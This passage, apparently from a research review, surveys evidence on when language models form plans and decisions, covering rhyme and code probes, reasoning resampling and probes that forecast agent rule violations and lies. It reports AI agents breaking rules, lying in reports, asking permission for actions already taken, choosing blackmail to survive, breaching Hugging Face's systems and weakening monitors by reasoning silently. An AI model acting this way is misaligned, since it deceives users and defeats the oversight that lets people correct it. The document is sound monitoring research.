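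The result is strong evidence that a probe can find information about a future word at a place where the model doesn't use it, but weaker evidence about which models plan. Swapping the hidden state at "fright" for the one at "fear" is close to changing the word the model has read, so it would change the rhyme both in a model that plans the whole line and in one that looks back for the rhyme at the last moment. A model could also store a plan at the last word and not use the newline. Ma and Rui measured only whether the rhyme changed, not whether the earlier words led up to it. They used five pairs of prompts, so the 63% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%.

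### Plans in code

Poetry is a special case because its form makes it clear that a rhyme is due. Nainani and colleagues looked for plans in programming, using a test that doesn't assume how far ahead a plan reaches. They count a model as planning for a later token if it has a feature that promotes that token, and suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes something in between and removes the later token from the output.

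In one task, Gemma-2-2B had to write a Python program that sorts a list of pairs by their second element. Programmers do this with an instruction that contains the number 1, since Python counts from 0. Eight tokens before the "1", when the model was about to write a comma, a feature that promoted "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

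Of 60 tasks that the model could solve, the method classified 13 as involving planning and 11 as improvised, and was inconclusive on the other 36. The same model improvised the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features that promoted "habit" had no effect until the last word.

If an intervention stops a model from writing a word, that is weaker evidence of a plan than if it makes the model write a word the researchers chose. Once the model continues differently after the comma, the rest of the line will differ whatever caused the change, so the original word can disappear even if the model never planned it. Lindsey and colleagues chose "green", and the model wrote a line that led to it.

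Even so, the code results suggest that the same model can plan at some points and improvise at others. Gemma-2-2B switched between the two on similar tasks, and sometimes from one token to the next. Some of its plans were bad. In one task, a version of the model without instruction training had features promoting two competing tokens and wrote the wrong formula. Suppressing the wrong token's features led it to the correct answer.

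### How the task affects the planning horizon

The distance that a model plans ahead is its planning horizon. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared horizons across tasks in small models that they trained for the purpose. They compressed all the hidden states from the prompt into one of a limited number of codes, $A$, and did the same for the final hidden state behind each later token, $B$. Then they measured the mutual information between the two:

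$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. It is 1 bit if each code has two equally likely values and the two codes always match.

In one task, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar, where most of the constraints are local. The information that the prompt's hidden states shared with later tokens fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token. This information stayed high along the whole path in a second task, where the model had to find a path through a network of numbered points and choosing a good first step required considering the later ones. On short paths, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first, which is consistent with the model working backwards from the goal.

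Each of these puzzles had two correct paths and one false one. On short paths, the model's hidden states shared about seven times as much information with the untaken correct path as with the false one. On longer paths, they shared about 1.5 times as much. A model can represent an option that it will not take, as with CICERO's betrayals.

Mutual information measures how strongly two things vary together, not whether one causes the other, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat it as a direct measure of planning. Their comparison does suggest that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task, so a model that plans only a few words of a poem could plan further in a task that requires it.

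### The next paragraph

A paragraph has far more tokens than a line of verse, and a model could represent its content roughly without representing any particular word. Pochinkov and colleagues took the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs. In one method, they inserted these states into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and generated text from it. In another, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to a summary vector of the next paragraph, which a separate program turned back into text.

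They scored each result by its similarity to the paragraph that the model actually wrote, with 1 meaning identical. The two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55. A blank prompt alone scored 0.20, and a blank prompt followed by the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50. So the hidden states at the break helped recover the paragraph about as well as its first five tokens did. The results often matched the paragraph's general subject, but usually not its details.

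The signal was weaker for whole texts. A similar map, applied to the hidden states at the end of the prompt before the model had written anything, recovered an at least loosely related subject in 61% of cases and even minimal detail in only 24%.

Pochinkov and colleagues also looked at when the next paragraph's topic appears in a model's hidden states. They had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and then ancient Mayan architecture. Text decoded from hidden states before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. They describe the model as relatively myopic because it mostly represents the paragraph it is writing.

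They count information about future text as evidence of planning if it can be decoded before that text is written, a standard that Hanna and Ameisen reject. The blank-prompt method shows that the model can use the hidden states to write about the topic, but not that a representation of the coming paragraph shaped anything the model wrote before the break. The low scores at that point suggest that it didn't.

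### From a line of verse to an agent's run

| Work | Models | What the model prepares for | Distance | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | A noun or number | The word just before it | Removing and boosting features |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The last word of a line | Six words | Suppressing and adding features |
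| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion | A rhyme or an answer | Up to a line, mostly its last words | Steering |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, up to 70 billion | A rhyme | About eight tokens | Probes and swapped hidden states |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2, 2 billion | A token in a program | Eight tokens in one example | Suppressing features |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Small models trained for the test | Points on a path | Up to four points | Shared information |
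| Pochinkov and colleagues | Open models, 3 and 9 billion | The topic of a paragraph | One paragraph | Decoding |

In experiments showing that a representation both causes a later word and shapes the words before it, the plan covers about one line of text at most. In the export case, the agent reads the policy and exports the table two steps later. If each step takes 300 tokens, a plan formed at the policy line would have to last for 600 tokens, around sixty times as long as the plans in these experiments. An agent that works from morning until afternoon might write hundreds of thousands of tokens. Researchers also did not look for a plan to break a rule or deceive anyone in any of these experiments.

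The short distances don't establish a limit on how far ahead a network can plan. In principle, thousands of tokens after the policy line, an agent could still use a hidden state from that line, just as Gemma-3-27B uses the hidden state at the newline, provided the line is still in its context. An agent can also write its plan down, which makes a hidden plan less necessary.

Most of the evidence comes from small open models, because researchers can examine their hidden states and have transcoders for some of them. Among larger models, there is detailed evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, planned a line. Size alone doesn't determine how a model handles a rhyme, since Llama-3.1-70B is much bigger than Gemma-3-27B but showed no sign of using the newline. Still, planning increased with size in most of these comparisons, and companies now run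 agents that are far more capable than any of these models. A 14-billion-parameter model's failure to plan a couplet is therefore weak evidence about how far ahead those agents plan.

Training may matter as much as size. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in basic training a model always continues from the correct text. Even if it gives "an" a low probability where "an" is right, the text it sees next contains "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model does continue from its own outputs, which may encourage more planning. Developers train agents this way on long tasks. The evidence from other kinds of later training is mixed. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models trained to follow instructions, but Hanna and Ameisen found such models slightly worse at choosing "an".

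A long plan might also be harder to find with these methods, which usually start from a known word such as "rabbit" and trace back. An agent could carry out a forbidden export with many different commands, so no single token would identify the plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction in the hidden states that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request, though they note that few researchers have tried this.

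## When a decision forms during written reasoning

If an agent writes its plan down, researchers can read it instead of looking for it in hidden states. But the written reasoning may not guide the agent, because a model can argue at length for something it was going to do anyway. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short and running the model again from that point.

### Rerunning a response from each sentence

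Researchers locate a decision point by resampling a finished response from the end of each sentence. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an early example of this work, looks for the sentences that have an outsized influence on a model's final answer.

The table applies the method to the export case, with invented numbers and 100 completions from each point.

| Last sentence before the cut | Completions that export the table |
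|---|---|
| (no reasoning yet) | 42 |
| 1. "The partner needs the customer table today." | 45 |
| 2. "The policy requires the owner's approval." | 28 |
| 3. "The partner is an approved vendor, so this may be covered." | 61 |
| 4. "I'll run the export and mention the policy afterwards." | 98 |
| 5. "The command needs a table name and a destination." | 99 |
| 6. "I should double-check that the policy allows this." | 97 |

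Recalling the policy makes the export less likely, and finding an excuse makes it more likely. The decision point is sentence 4, because almost all completions that continue from it export the table. Sentence 6 reads like a real check, but it comes too late to change the outcome.

These counts are subject to chance. If the true rate is $p$ and there are $M$ completions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

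Near $p = 0.5$, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 completions and 16 with 10. With 100 completions, the rise from 42% to 45% could easily be noise, while the fall from 45% to 28% is probably real. With only 10, nobody could be confident that either change was real.

When the written reasoning is cut short and resampled from that point, the model recomputes the same hidden states from the remaining tokens. A hidden plan that formed as the model read the policy would therefore be there at the start of every completion, so resampling can't show whether a plan or a strong disposition determined the outcome.

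### How often the outcome is open

Kortukov and colleagues resampled four open reasoning models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on six behaviours. Multiple-choice questions tested whether the model would take a small reward now over a larger one later, seek wealth, or try to keep itself running. For the other three behaviours, the model wrote freely, and the researchers recorded whether it complied with a harmful request, obeyed an instruction planted in its input data, or sided with a user who was in the wrong.

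A model's ten responses differed on 23% to 88% of prompts, which probably underestimates the share of prompts on which its behaviour was uncertain. If a model shows a behaviour 95% of the time on a given prompt, all ten responses will show it about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, and the researchers would then count that prompt as certain.

On the uncertain prompts, something during the response settles the outcome. Sentences that considered one of the options often shifted the odds, as one would expect if the model were deliberating. But small differences in wording could also matter, as with the openings "Okay" and "Alright". Those came from the smallest model's responses to a single harmful request, and part of the gap between 70% and 40% could be chance, because the researchers ran only 10 to 30 completions from each point. If the gap is real, a person could not tell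 from the two openings which response was more likely to end badly.

### Predicting the outcome without rerunning

Resampling is too slow to use on a working agent. Drawing ten completions after each sentence of a 60-sentence response requires 600 completions. Kortukov and colleagues therefore trained probes to estimate the same probabilities from the hidden state at the end of each sentence.

Across 24 combinations of model and behaviour, the probes correctly identified whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, and their accuracy was above 70% in 20 of the combinations. These accuracies are hard to interpret alone because some behaviours were rare. One model, gpt-oss-20b, chose the wealth-seeking answer in only about 8% of its responses, so a probe that always predicted "no" would usually be right. The probes' probability estimates are more informative, because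 they were closer to the truth than guessing the average in every combination. They were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points on the free-form tests and by 20 to 30 on the multiple-choice ones.

Kortukov and colleagues then trained a second set of probes only on the models' final answers, where the behaviour had already happened. Researchers usually find directions for steering in a similar way. The second set recognised a behaviour in finished text about as well as the first, but was much worse at forecasting it from the early and middle parts of the reasoning. The researchers conclude that models have both detection features, which respond to behaviour already in the text, and prediction features, which carry information about behaviour still to come.

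In the export case, a probe trained on finished exports might respond to export commands and to phrases such as "I have sent the file". Neither exists while the agent is still reading the policy, so the probe would give no warning. Some of the difference may also arise because final answers and reasoning are different kinds of text, and probes often perform worse on text unlike what they were trained on.

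Kortukov and colleagues suggest that prediction features capture what a model intends. The features could also reflect where the written reasoning is heading, which a careful reader might judge from the text alone. Either way, the forecasts are accurate enough to help change the model's behaviour. In one method, the model proposed ten versions of each sentence and the program kept the one that a probe scored lowest for the behaviour. The smallest model's rate of complying with harmful requests fell from 70% to 29%. When the program kept the highest-scoring version instead, the rate rose to about 90%. Because this method changes the text and doesn't directly edit the hidden states, it can't establish that the model itself uses the prediction features.

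### Reasoning that decides and reasoning that rationalises

When all ten responses agree, Kortukov and colleagues assume that the model had decided before it began to reason. If it had, its written reasoning is a rationalisation, meaning an argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

Agreement across repeated samples is weak evidence that a model had reached its decision before it began reasoning, because reasoning can be necessary and still always lead to the same result. For example, a model that works out 17 × 24 in writing may get 408 ten times out of ten without having represented 408 before it did the multiplication.

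A more direct test is to stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer at once. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They also trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its hidden states, and had another language model read the text and judge whether the reasoning had reached an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader of the text can, the model is writing deliberation that no longer reflects its internal state.

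On a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the reader caught up only later. On graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference in how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy grew during the reasoning. The difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a good deal of that model's reasoning seemed to be for show even on hard questions.

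Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the answer settles. They forced an answer after each sentence $i$ and recorded the model's confidence in it, $p_i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning and 0.25, 0.22, 0.90 and 0.93 after each of the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.68. Real responses often had a jump like this. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning in that model, but often only 13% to 23% of the way through in Gemma 4 26B.

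The text after the boundary often contained doubts and rechecks, but these had little effect on the answer. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in the text up to the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it. When they altered half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the outcome. This slightly overstates the result, since altering half the numbers in the later reasoning still changed more than a quarter of the answers.

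A commitment boundary differs slightly from a decision point, because forcing an answer shows what the model would answer if it had to stop now, while resampling shows where it would end up if it continued. In the multiplication example, resampling would show that the outcome was settled from the start, even though forcing an answer then would show that the model didn't have it yet.

These studies don't show how often reasoning is merely rationalisation, because each result depends on the questions the researchers chose. Scalena and colleagues kept only responses in which reasoning had clearly helped, which removed the plainest cases of rationalisation. Models may also decide whether to break a rule differently from how they answer a factual question. A model can recall the answer to an easy factual question. Choosing between two options in a wealth-seeking question takes no more computation,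 yet Kortukov and colleagues found that many such choices were still open when the reasoning began.

### Decisions about actions

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the choice between calling a tool and replying without one, which is closer to an agent's work. They trained probes on the hidden state just before the first word of reasoning. In two small open models on two tests, the probes predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.9. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, report similar accuracy in predicting models' final answers on most of their tasks.

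An early forecast like this doesn't have to come from a decision. Many of the prompts offered no tool that suited the request, so the probe might only be detecting whether a suitable tool was available. The probe's performance also dropped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then returned to nearly perfect by the end. If the model had already made a firm decision, the probe might be expected to keep detecting it, although the model could have stored the decision at an earlier token that the probe wasn't applied to.

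Steering gives stronger evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues used those early hidden states to steer the models towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed the choice in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the test and whether they steered towards or away from the call. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no choices.

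The written reasoning often supported the decision that steering pushed the model toward. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B, one of the models, to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool could set the volume. Normally it explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it concluded in its reasoning that it should set the volume to 100. On one test, two judge models agreed about how the reasoning had changed in 58 cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, they judged that it had invented facts or user wishes to justify the call.

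A model can argue fluently for a choice that someone else imposed on it, but this doesn't establish that its ordinary reasoning works the same way. The researchers also kept steering the model while it reasoned and answered, so the steering could have acted when the model made its choice instead of through an early decision.

### Reasoning that drifts

Some outcomes form gradually over several sentences of reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each chose a response that followed the hint without mentioning it.

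They then placed the opening of each hinted response after a copy of the question without the hint and had the model complete it 100 times, first from one sentence, then from two, and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the hinted reasoning. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack. The word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, was 30% less common in hinted responses.

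Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". A deadline could affect the export case in the same way. The agent might recall the policy less fully and settle for the first excuse it finds, without ever writing that it is ignoring the policy because of the deadline. The text would help cause the export, but a monitor would find no single sentence in which the agent decided on it.

Training could produce this kind of bias. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that gains reward for finishing tasks and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the reward for finishing is 10, the penalty for a detected violation is 30, and the monitor catches one violation in ten. An agent that breaks the rule to finish then gets 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7 on average, while one that obeys the rule and can't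 finish gets nothing. Training would favour the violation and any reasoning that tends to lead to it, such as arguments that the rule doesn't apply. Baum argues that this can happen even if nobody grades the reasoning. The argument is about incentives, so it doesn't show how often training has this effect.

An agent trained this way might have no plan to export anything when it starts to reason. It would be disposed to find excuses, and would export the table only if it found one.

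### How far a monitor can trust the text

Written reasoning can mislead a reader even when the model needs it to reach its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a case, distinct from rationalisation, in which the model has to produce the tokens but the words don't describe the computation they support, which happens in hidden states.

A monitor doesn't always need an accurate account, though. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that whether reasoning reflects the underlying computation and whether a monitor can use it to catch misbehaviour need separate evidence. An agent might write "I'll export the table because the partner is approved" when the deadline was the real cause, and a monitor would still detect the export despite the false reason.

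Macar and colleagues found something similar in a test where a model could blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. The model's reasoning sometimes included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these statements made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out how to carry out the blackmail had more effect on the choice. A reader who saw a statement about survival would still have been right to expect blackmail, even though the stated motive was not the cause.

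Misbehaviour that requires a lot of reasoning, as keeping a false story consistent over a long run might, should be easier to catch because the model has to do some of that reasoning in text. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports support for this across eleven models. The result holds only if models don't hide their reasoning in innocent-looking text. It also offers little protection against simple violations, such as exporting a table, which takes one command.

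Models can work out more and more without writing, and this ability is growing quickly. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), also from the institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Most of the experiments on when decisions form used much weaker models, which probably needed written reasoning more often.

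### Plans that the agent writes down

A plan written in an agent's reasoning or notes fits Bratman's account of intention better than most of the hidden states that researchers have found. Suppose the agent writes "Export the table first, then tell the owner". The model computes every later token from a context that includes this sentence, so it can treat the export as settled and stop considering whether to ask for approval. Like Bratman's partial plans, the sentence leaves details open, such as the file name and destination, which the model can choose later.

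A written plan can also last much longer than the plans for rhymes. During a long task, the program running an agent may have to clear old text from the context. The model can then no longer use the hidden states it computed from that text, but it can still read a note it saved to a file.

Researchers can test whether a written sentence plays this role. Macar and colleagues deleted a sentence, had the model write a different one, and checked whether the same idea came back later. If it did, they removed it again. Statements about self-preservation disappeared for good after about one to four removals. Important planning statements were harder to remove, and removing them changed the outcome more. This is some evidence that the planning statements have the persistence and influence on action that Bratman expects of an intention.

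If a model keeps producing the same plan after researchers delete the sentence that states it, that sentence can't be the plan's only source. The model may be rebuilding the plan from earlier text, or the situation may favour that plan so strongly that the model reaches it every time. In either case, the sentence is a useful warning even though the plan didn't begin there.

A sentence also doesn't work as a plan just because it is in the context. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, and these usually had almost no effect on the outcome. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail completely. Models often ignored or soon contradicted text that didn't fit their own reasoning.

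A monitor can read a written plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI found that a monitor detected cheating on tasks far more effectively when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, partly because the model often wrote things like "Let's hack".

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitor of written reasoning it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No such monitor was running during these tests. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

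OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, so the same monitor might give less warning of an unfamiliar one. OpenAI claims that the monitor would have caught the first relevant activity, and by then the agents were already communicating and using the internet in ways that the tests did not allow. The estimate therefore doesn't imply that they were planning to breach Hugging Face a day ahead.

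## Forecasting an agent's violation or lie before it happens

An agent can export a forbidden table with one command and hardly any reasoning, so a monitor that relies on written plans may have nothing to read until the last moment. Two papers from October 2026 report attempts to forecast violations or lies from hidden states instead, and their main results seem to disagree. Just after the agent had read the rule, Fayyazi and colleagues could barely tell which runs would end in a violation. Li and colleagues predicted lies roughly as well seven steps ahead as right before they happened. Much of the disagreement comes from which runs each group compared.

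### One task in two versions

Fayyazi and colleagues built 24 kinds of office task, such as exporting data, granting access and managing backups. Each task has two versions, and a single fact makes a critical action forbidden in one and permitted in the other. The request, the tools and the seed (the number that fixes the random choices in sampling) are the same in both. The researchers had to scramble the seeds because a probe could decode unscrambled seeds from the hidden states, and those seeds could have revealed the version.

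The study covers more than 200,000 runs from four open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. On new tasks, after reading a fact that meant an action was forbidden, Gemma-4 took it anyway in 13% of runs, gpt-oss in 5%, Muse-Glimmer in 3% and Qwen3.8 in 2%.

The researchers trained probes on one set of scenarios, froze them, and tested them on new scenarios. For readings taken just before an action, the negative cases included the same critical action from the version of the scenario where it was permitted. They compared runs only within the same model and kind of task, then averaged the results. Otherwise a probe could score well just by recognising the kinds of task in which violations are common.

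### Before the deciding fact appears

For actions that the agents took before they had seen the deciding fact, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.51, which is chance. This agrees with their proof that no monitor can tell the two versions apart until the fact appears. Up to then, any alarm computed from the run must satisfy

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{forbidden}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{permitted})$$

The measured figure, which comes from the development tasks, is therefore a check that nothing in the experiment leaked.

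The proof does not stop anyone from estimating how the model would act if the fact turned out one way. Before the agent opens the policy page, the risk is

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{forbidden}) \times P(\text{agent acts} \mid \text{forbidden})$$

Suppose half of urgent export tasks and half of ordinary ones turn out to be forbidden, and that in earlier tests the agent exported anyway in 40% of forbidden urgent tasks and 2% of forbidden ordinary ones. The risk of a violation is then 20% in an urgent task and 1% in an ordinary one, so a monitor can watch the urgent task more closely.

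The chance-level result is also compatible with an early plan. If an agent had decided at the start to export the table regardless of the policy page, its hidden states would contain that plan in both versions. A probe that detected the plan every time would still score 0.5 at telling the versions apart, because it would find the plan in both.

Outside a test, two situations rarely stay identical until a single line appears. A folder called "restricted" or a nervous message from a colleague may hint at the rule much earlier. The proof applies only up to the first such difference, so a monitor in a real office might have useful evidence before the agent reads the rule.

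Sometimes an agent never looks up the facts that would show its action breaks a rule. Fayyazi and colleagues also tested agents in a simulation of an airline's customer service. gpt-oss had never looked up about two thirds of the bookings it cancelled against policy, so its hidden states couldn't contain the facts that made those cancellations wrong. The remedy is for the system to fetch the deciding fact before it lets the action run. In live runs of the office tasks with gpt-oss, a detector combined with such a check cut violations from 13.7% to 4.2%, although task success fell by 4.6 percentage points.

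### From the rule to the command

Fayyazi and colleagues compared their probes with two monitors that read text. One is a classifier trained on the words of earlier runs. The other is a language model with no special training that estimates the chance of a violation from the history and the agent's reasoning. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Moment | What the forecast has to separate | Probe | Text classifier | Language model |
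|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the fact | Runs that will break the rule and runs that won't | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Two actions before the violation | Runs heading for a violation and other runs | 0.660 | 0.714 | |
| One action before | The same | 0.756 | 0.778 | |
| Just before the command | Violations and the agents' other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Just before the command | Violations and the same action when permitted | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
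| Just before the command | Violations and both of these | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

The rise from 0.58 to 0.94 reflects different groups of runs and different tasks for the probe. Just after the fact appears, the probe has to pick out future violators among agents that have all read a prohibition, while just before the command it has to pick out a violating action among many mostly innocent ones. The rows in between leave out agents that acted quickly, since only half of the violating runs had two relevant actions between the fact and the violation.

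Just after the violation or lie, the probe scored 0.58, which is better than chance and slightly better than either text monitor. On the cases that the language model also scored, the probe led by 0.065. Part of that lead may arise because the language model ran out of room to reason in 48% of cases and had to answer anyway. However, the probe's lead was larger, at 0.16, on the cases where the language model finished reasoning.

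Much of this early signal comes from violations that are already close. When the violation was the agent's next action, the probe scored 0.73 and the language model 0.76, but the probe scored only 0.55 when the violation was further off. So if an agent has just read a rule that it will break several actions later, the probe detects almost nothing. The agent may not have decided anything yet, or a linear probe may be unable to detect what it has decided.

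Two actions before the violation, the text classifier is clearly ahead. One action before, its lead is within the margin of error. By the end of the reasoning that leads to the command, every method does well. A preregistered test of whether the probe would beat the text monitors at this point failed. The probe was better at distinguishing violations from the agents' other actions, but worse at distinguishing them from the same actions when permitted. In those cases, the permission is written in the text that the monitors read.

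Even when the prompt told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, the language model still flagged 96% of the violating turns, compared with 85% for the probe.

Just before the command, the probe's advantage is its speed. It scores an action in less than a tenth of a second, even with an extra pass through the agent's model, while the language model takes about 33 seconds. The probe is therefore fast enough for a system to hold back every command until it has been scored. At the threshold the researchers chose, the probe flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of permitted critical actions.

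The probe forecasts violations less accurately for kinds of rule it wasn't trained on. The researchers retrained it eight times, each time leaving out one family of tasks, such as those about credentials or deletion. They then tested how well it could distinguish violations in the omitted family from the same actions when they were permitted. The average AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.90 when training had covered every family. For rules about budgets and service levels, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64.

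Commercial models sometimes make a false statement in plain text before they break a rule. Fayyazi and colleagues examined 894 booking changes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini made in the airline test. Of these changes, 227 broke the airline's policy, and in 26% of those the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look permitted. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that a three-day-old booking was less than 24 hours old, then cancelled it with a full refund. No agent did this before any of the 667 permitted changes. A monitor could check such statements against the booking record before the change goes through, without access to hidden states. But even after a correction for cases that the researchers' judge missed, about 60% of the violations had no such false statement before them.

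### Forecasting the false report

After knowingly breaking a rule, an agent still has to write its report, and models differ greatly in how often that report is false. The rate was 5% for Gemma-4, 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen3.8 and 71% for Muse-Glimmer.

Before reporting, an agent sometimes asks permission for an action it has already taken, usually as if the action were still pending, as Muse-Glimmer did with the reserved cluster. Fayyazi and colleagues studied 1,081 knowing violations by Muse-Glimmer, Gemma-4 and gpt-oss, and found that 70% of the reports were false when the agent had made such a request, compared with 8% when it hadn't. The request is a useful warning for Gemma-4 and gpt-oss, which seldom make one but lie far more often when they do. Muse-Glimmer lies in about 70% of its reports whether or not it makes such a request, so the warning doesn't work for that model.

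The researchers also read hidden states just before the report. On the same 1,081 violations, the probe predicted the lie with an AUROC of 0.745. Nearly all of this predictive power came from lies that followed a late request for permission. For other lies, the AUROC was 0.56, close to guessing.

The comparisons with text monitors again have mixed results:

- Without any pressure on the agent, the text classifier scored 0.76 and the probe 0.67, though the difference could be chance.
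- When the prompt told the agent to keep permissions out of its reasoning, the probe scored 0.81 and the language model 0.65. This lead passed a test registered in advance. The text classifier scored 0.78, too close to the probe to call a winner.
- When the prompt only told the agent that its reasoning was monitored, the text classifier scored 0.94 and the probe 0.55, in a group of just 47 runs.

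A combination of several probes did better, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.82 for the text classifier and 0.68 for the language model. With the threshold set to flag 10% of honest reports, the combination caught 60% of the lies, the text classifier 55% and the language model 11%. These figures come from 65 lies and exclude Muse-Glimmer, the model that lies most.

The forecast of a lie therefore comes before the lie but after the violation, too late to stop an export.

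### Forecasting a lie seven steps early

Li and colleagues studied a different kind of lie by giving Qwen3-14B tasks it couldn't complete, because a tool was broken or a file was missing, irrelevant or replaced by a local decoy. The model could report the problem or cover it up, for instance by inventing the file's contents. They used GPT-5.6 to write additional tasks in five settings and checked them by hand. They trained a detector on 750 honest and 750 deceptive runs and tested it on 250 of each.

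Every run in this experiment contains an obstacle, whether it ends honestly or not. The proof about the deciding fact doesn't apply, because the honest and dishonest runs differ in what the agent does, not in a fact that has yet to appear.

The detector sees only the steps before the "decisive step", where the agent's output first reveals how the run will end, for example by creating a fake file or admitting that a download failed. It averages the hidden states over the tokens in each step and then over the steps, separately for each layer. It then compares the result $G$ with those from the honest training runs, $R_H$, and the deceptive ones, $R_D$:

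$$s(G) = D(G, R_H) - D(G, R_D)$$

Here $D$ is a distance measure that the detector learns, so a high score means the run looks more like the deceptive ones.

The AUROC was 0.894 when the detector used every step before the decisive one. The researchers then dropped the last one to seven of these steps, training a new detector each time. The AUROC stayed between 0.849 and 0.904 and was highest with seven steps dropped.

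In a second experiment, the researchers gave the same eight detectors only the first step of the run, then the first two, and so on. The average AUROC was 0.512 after one step and 0.800 after ten.

Counting back from the decisive step and counting forward from the start can give very different results for the same run. If a run has 18 steps before the decisive one, dropping the last seven leaves steps 1 to 11, so the detector still receives more than half of them. A run with only four steps before the decisive one has nothing left, so it is excluded. The figure of 0.904 can therefore only describe runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one, whereas the figure of 0.512 can also include shorter runs.

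Li and colleagues don't report how many test runs were long enough to count at seven steps. They say that runs are longer in two of the five settings, where workflows have several tasks, so most of the runs that count probably come from those two.

The scores also suggest that the long runs are easier to classify. All eight detectors did better with the last seven steps removed than with all steps included. One, trained with the last two steps missing, scored 0.784 on all steps and 0.914 with seven removed. Removing the latest evidence shouldn't make a lie easier to forecast, but a change in which runs are being compared would explain the improvement.

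Long runs could be easier simply because the lies among them came mostly from one setting, which a detector could recognise. During training, Li and colleagues discouraged the detector from relying on differences between settings among runs with the same ending. But their AUROC pools all five settings, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures of Fayyazi and colleagues, who compared runs within each kind of task.

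The same problem affects the rise from 0.512 to 0.800. The later figure includes only runs of at least ten steps, so some of the rise may come from excluding shorter runs. At eleven steps, most detectors fell back close to chance, perhaps because few runs were left.

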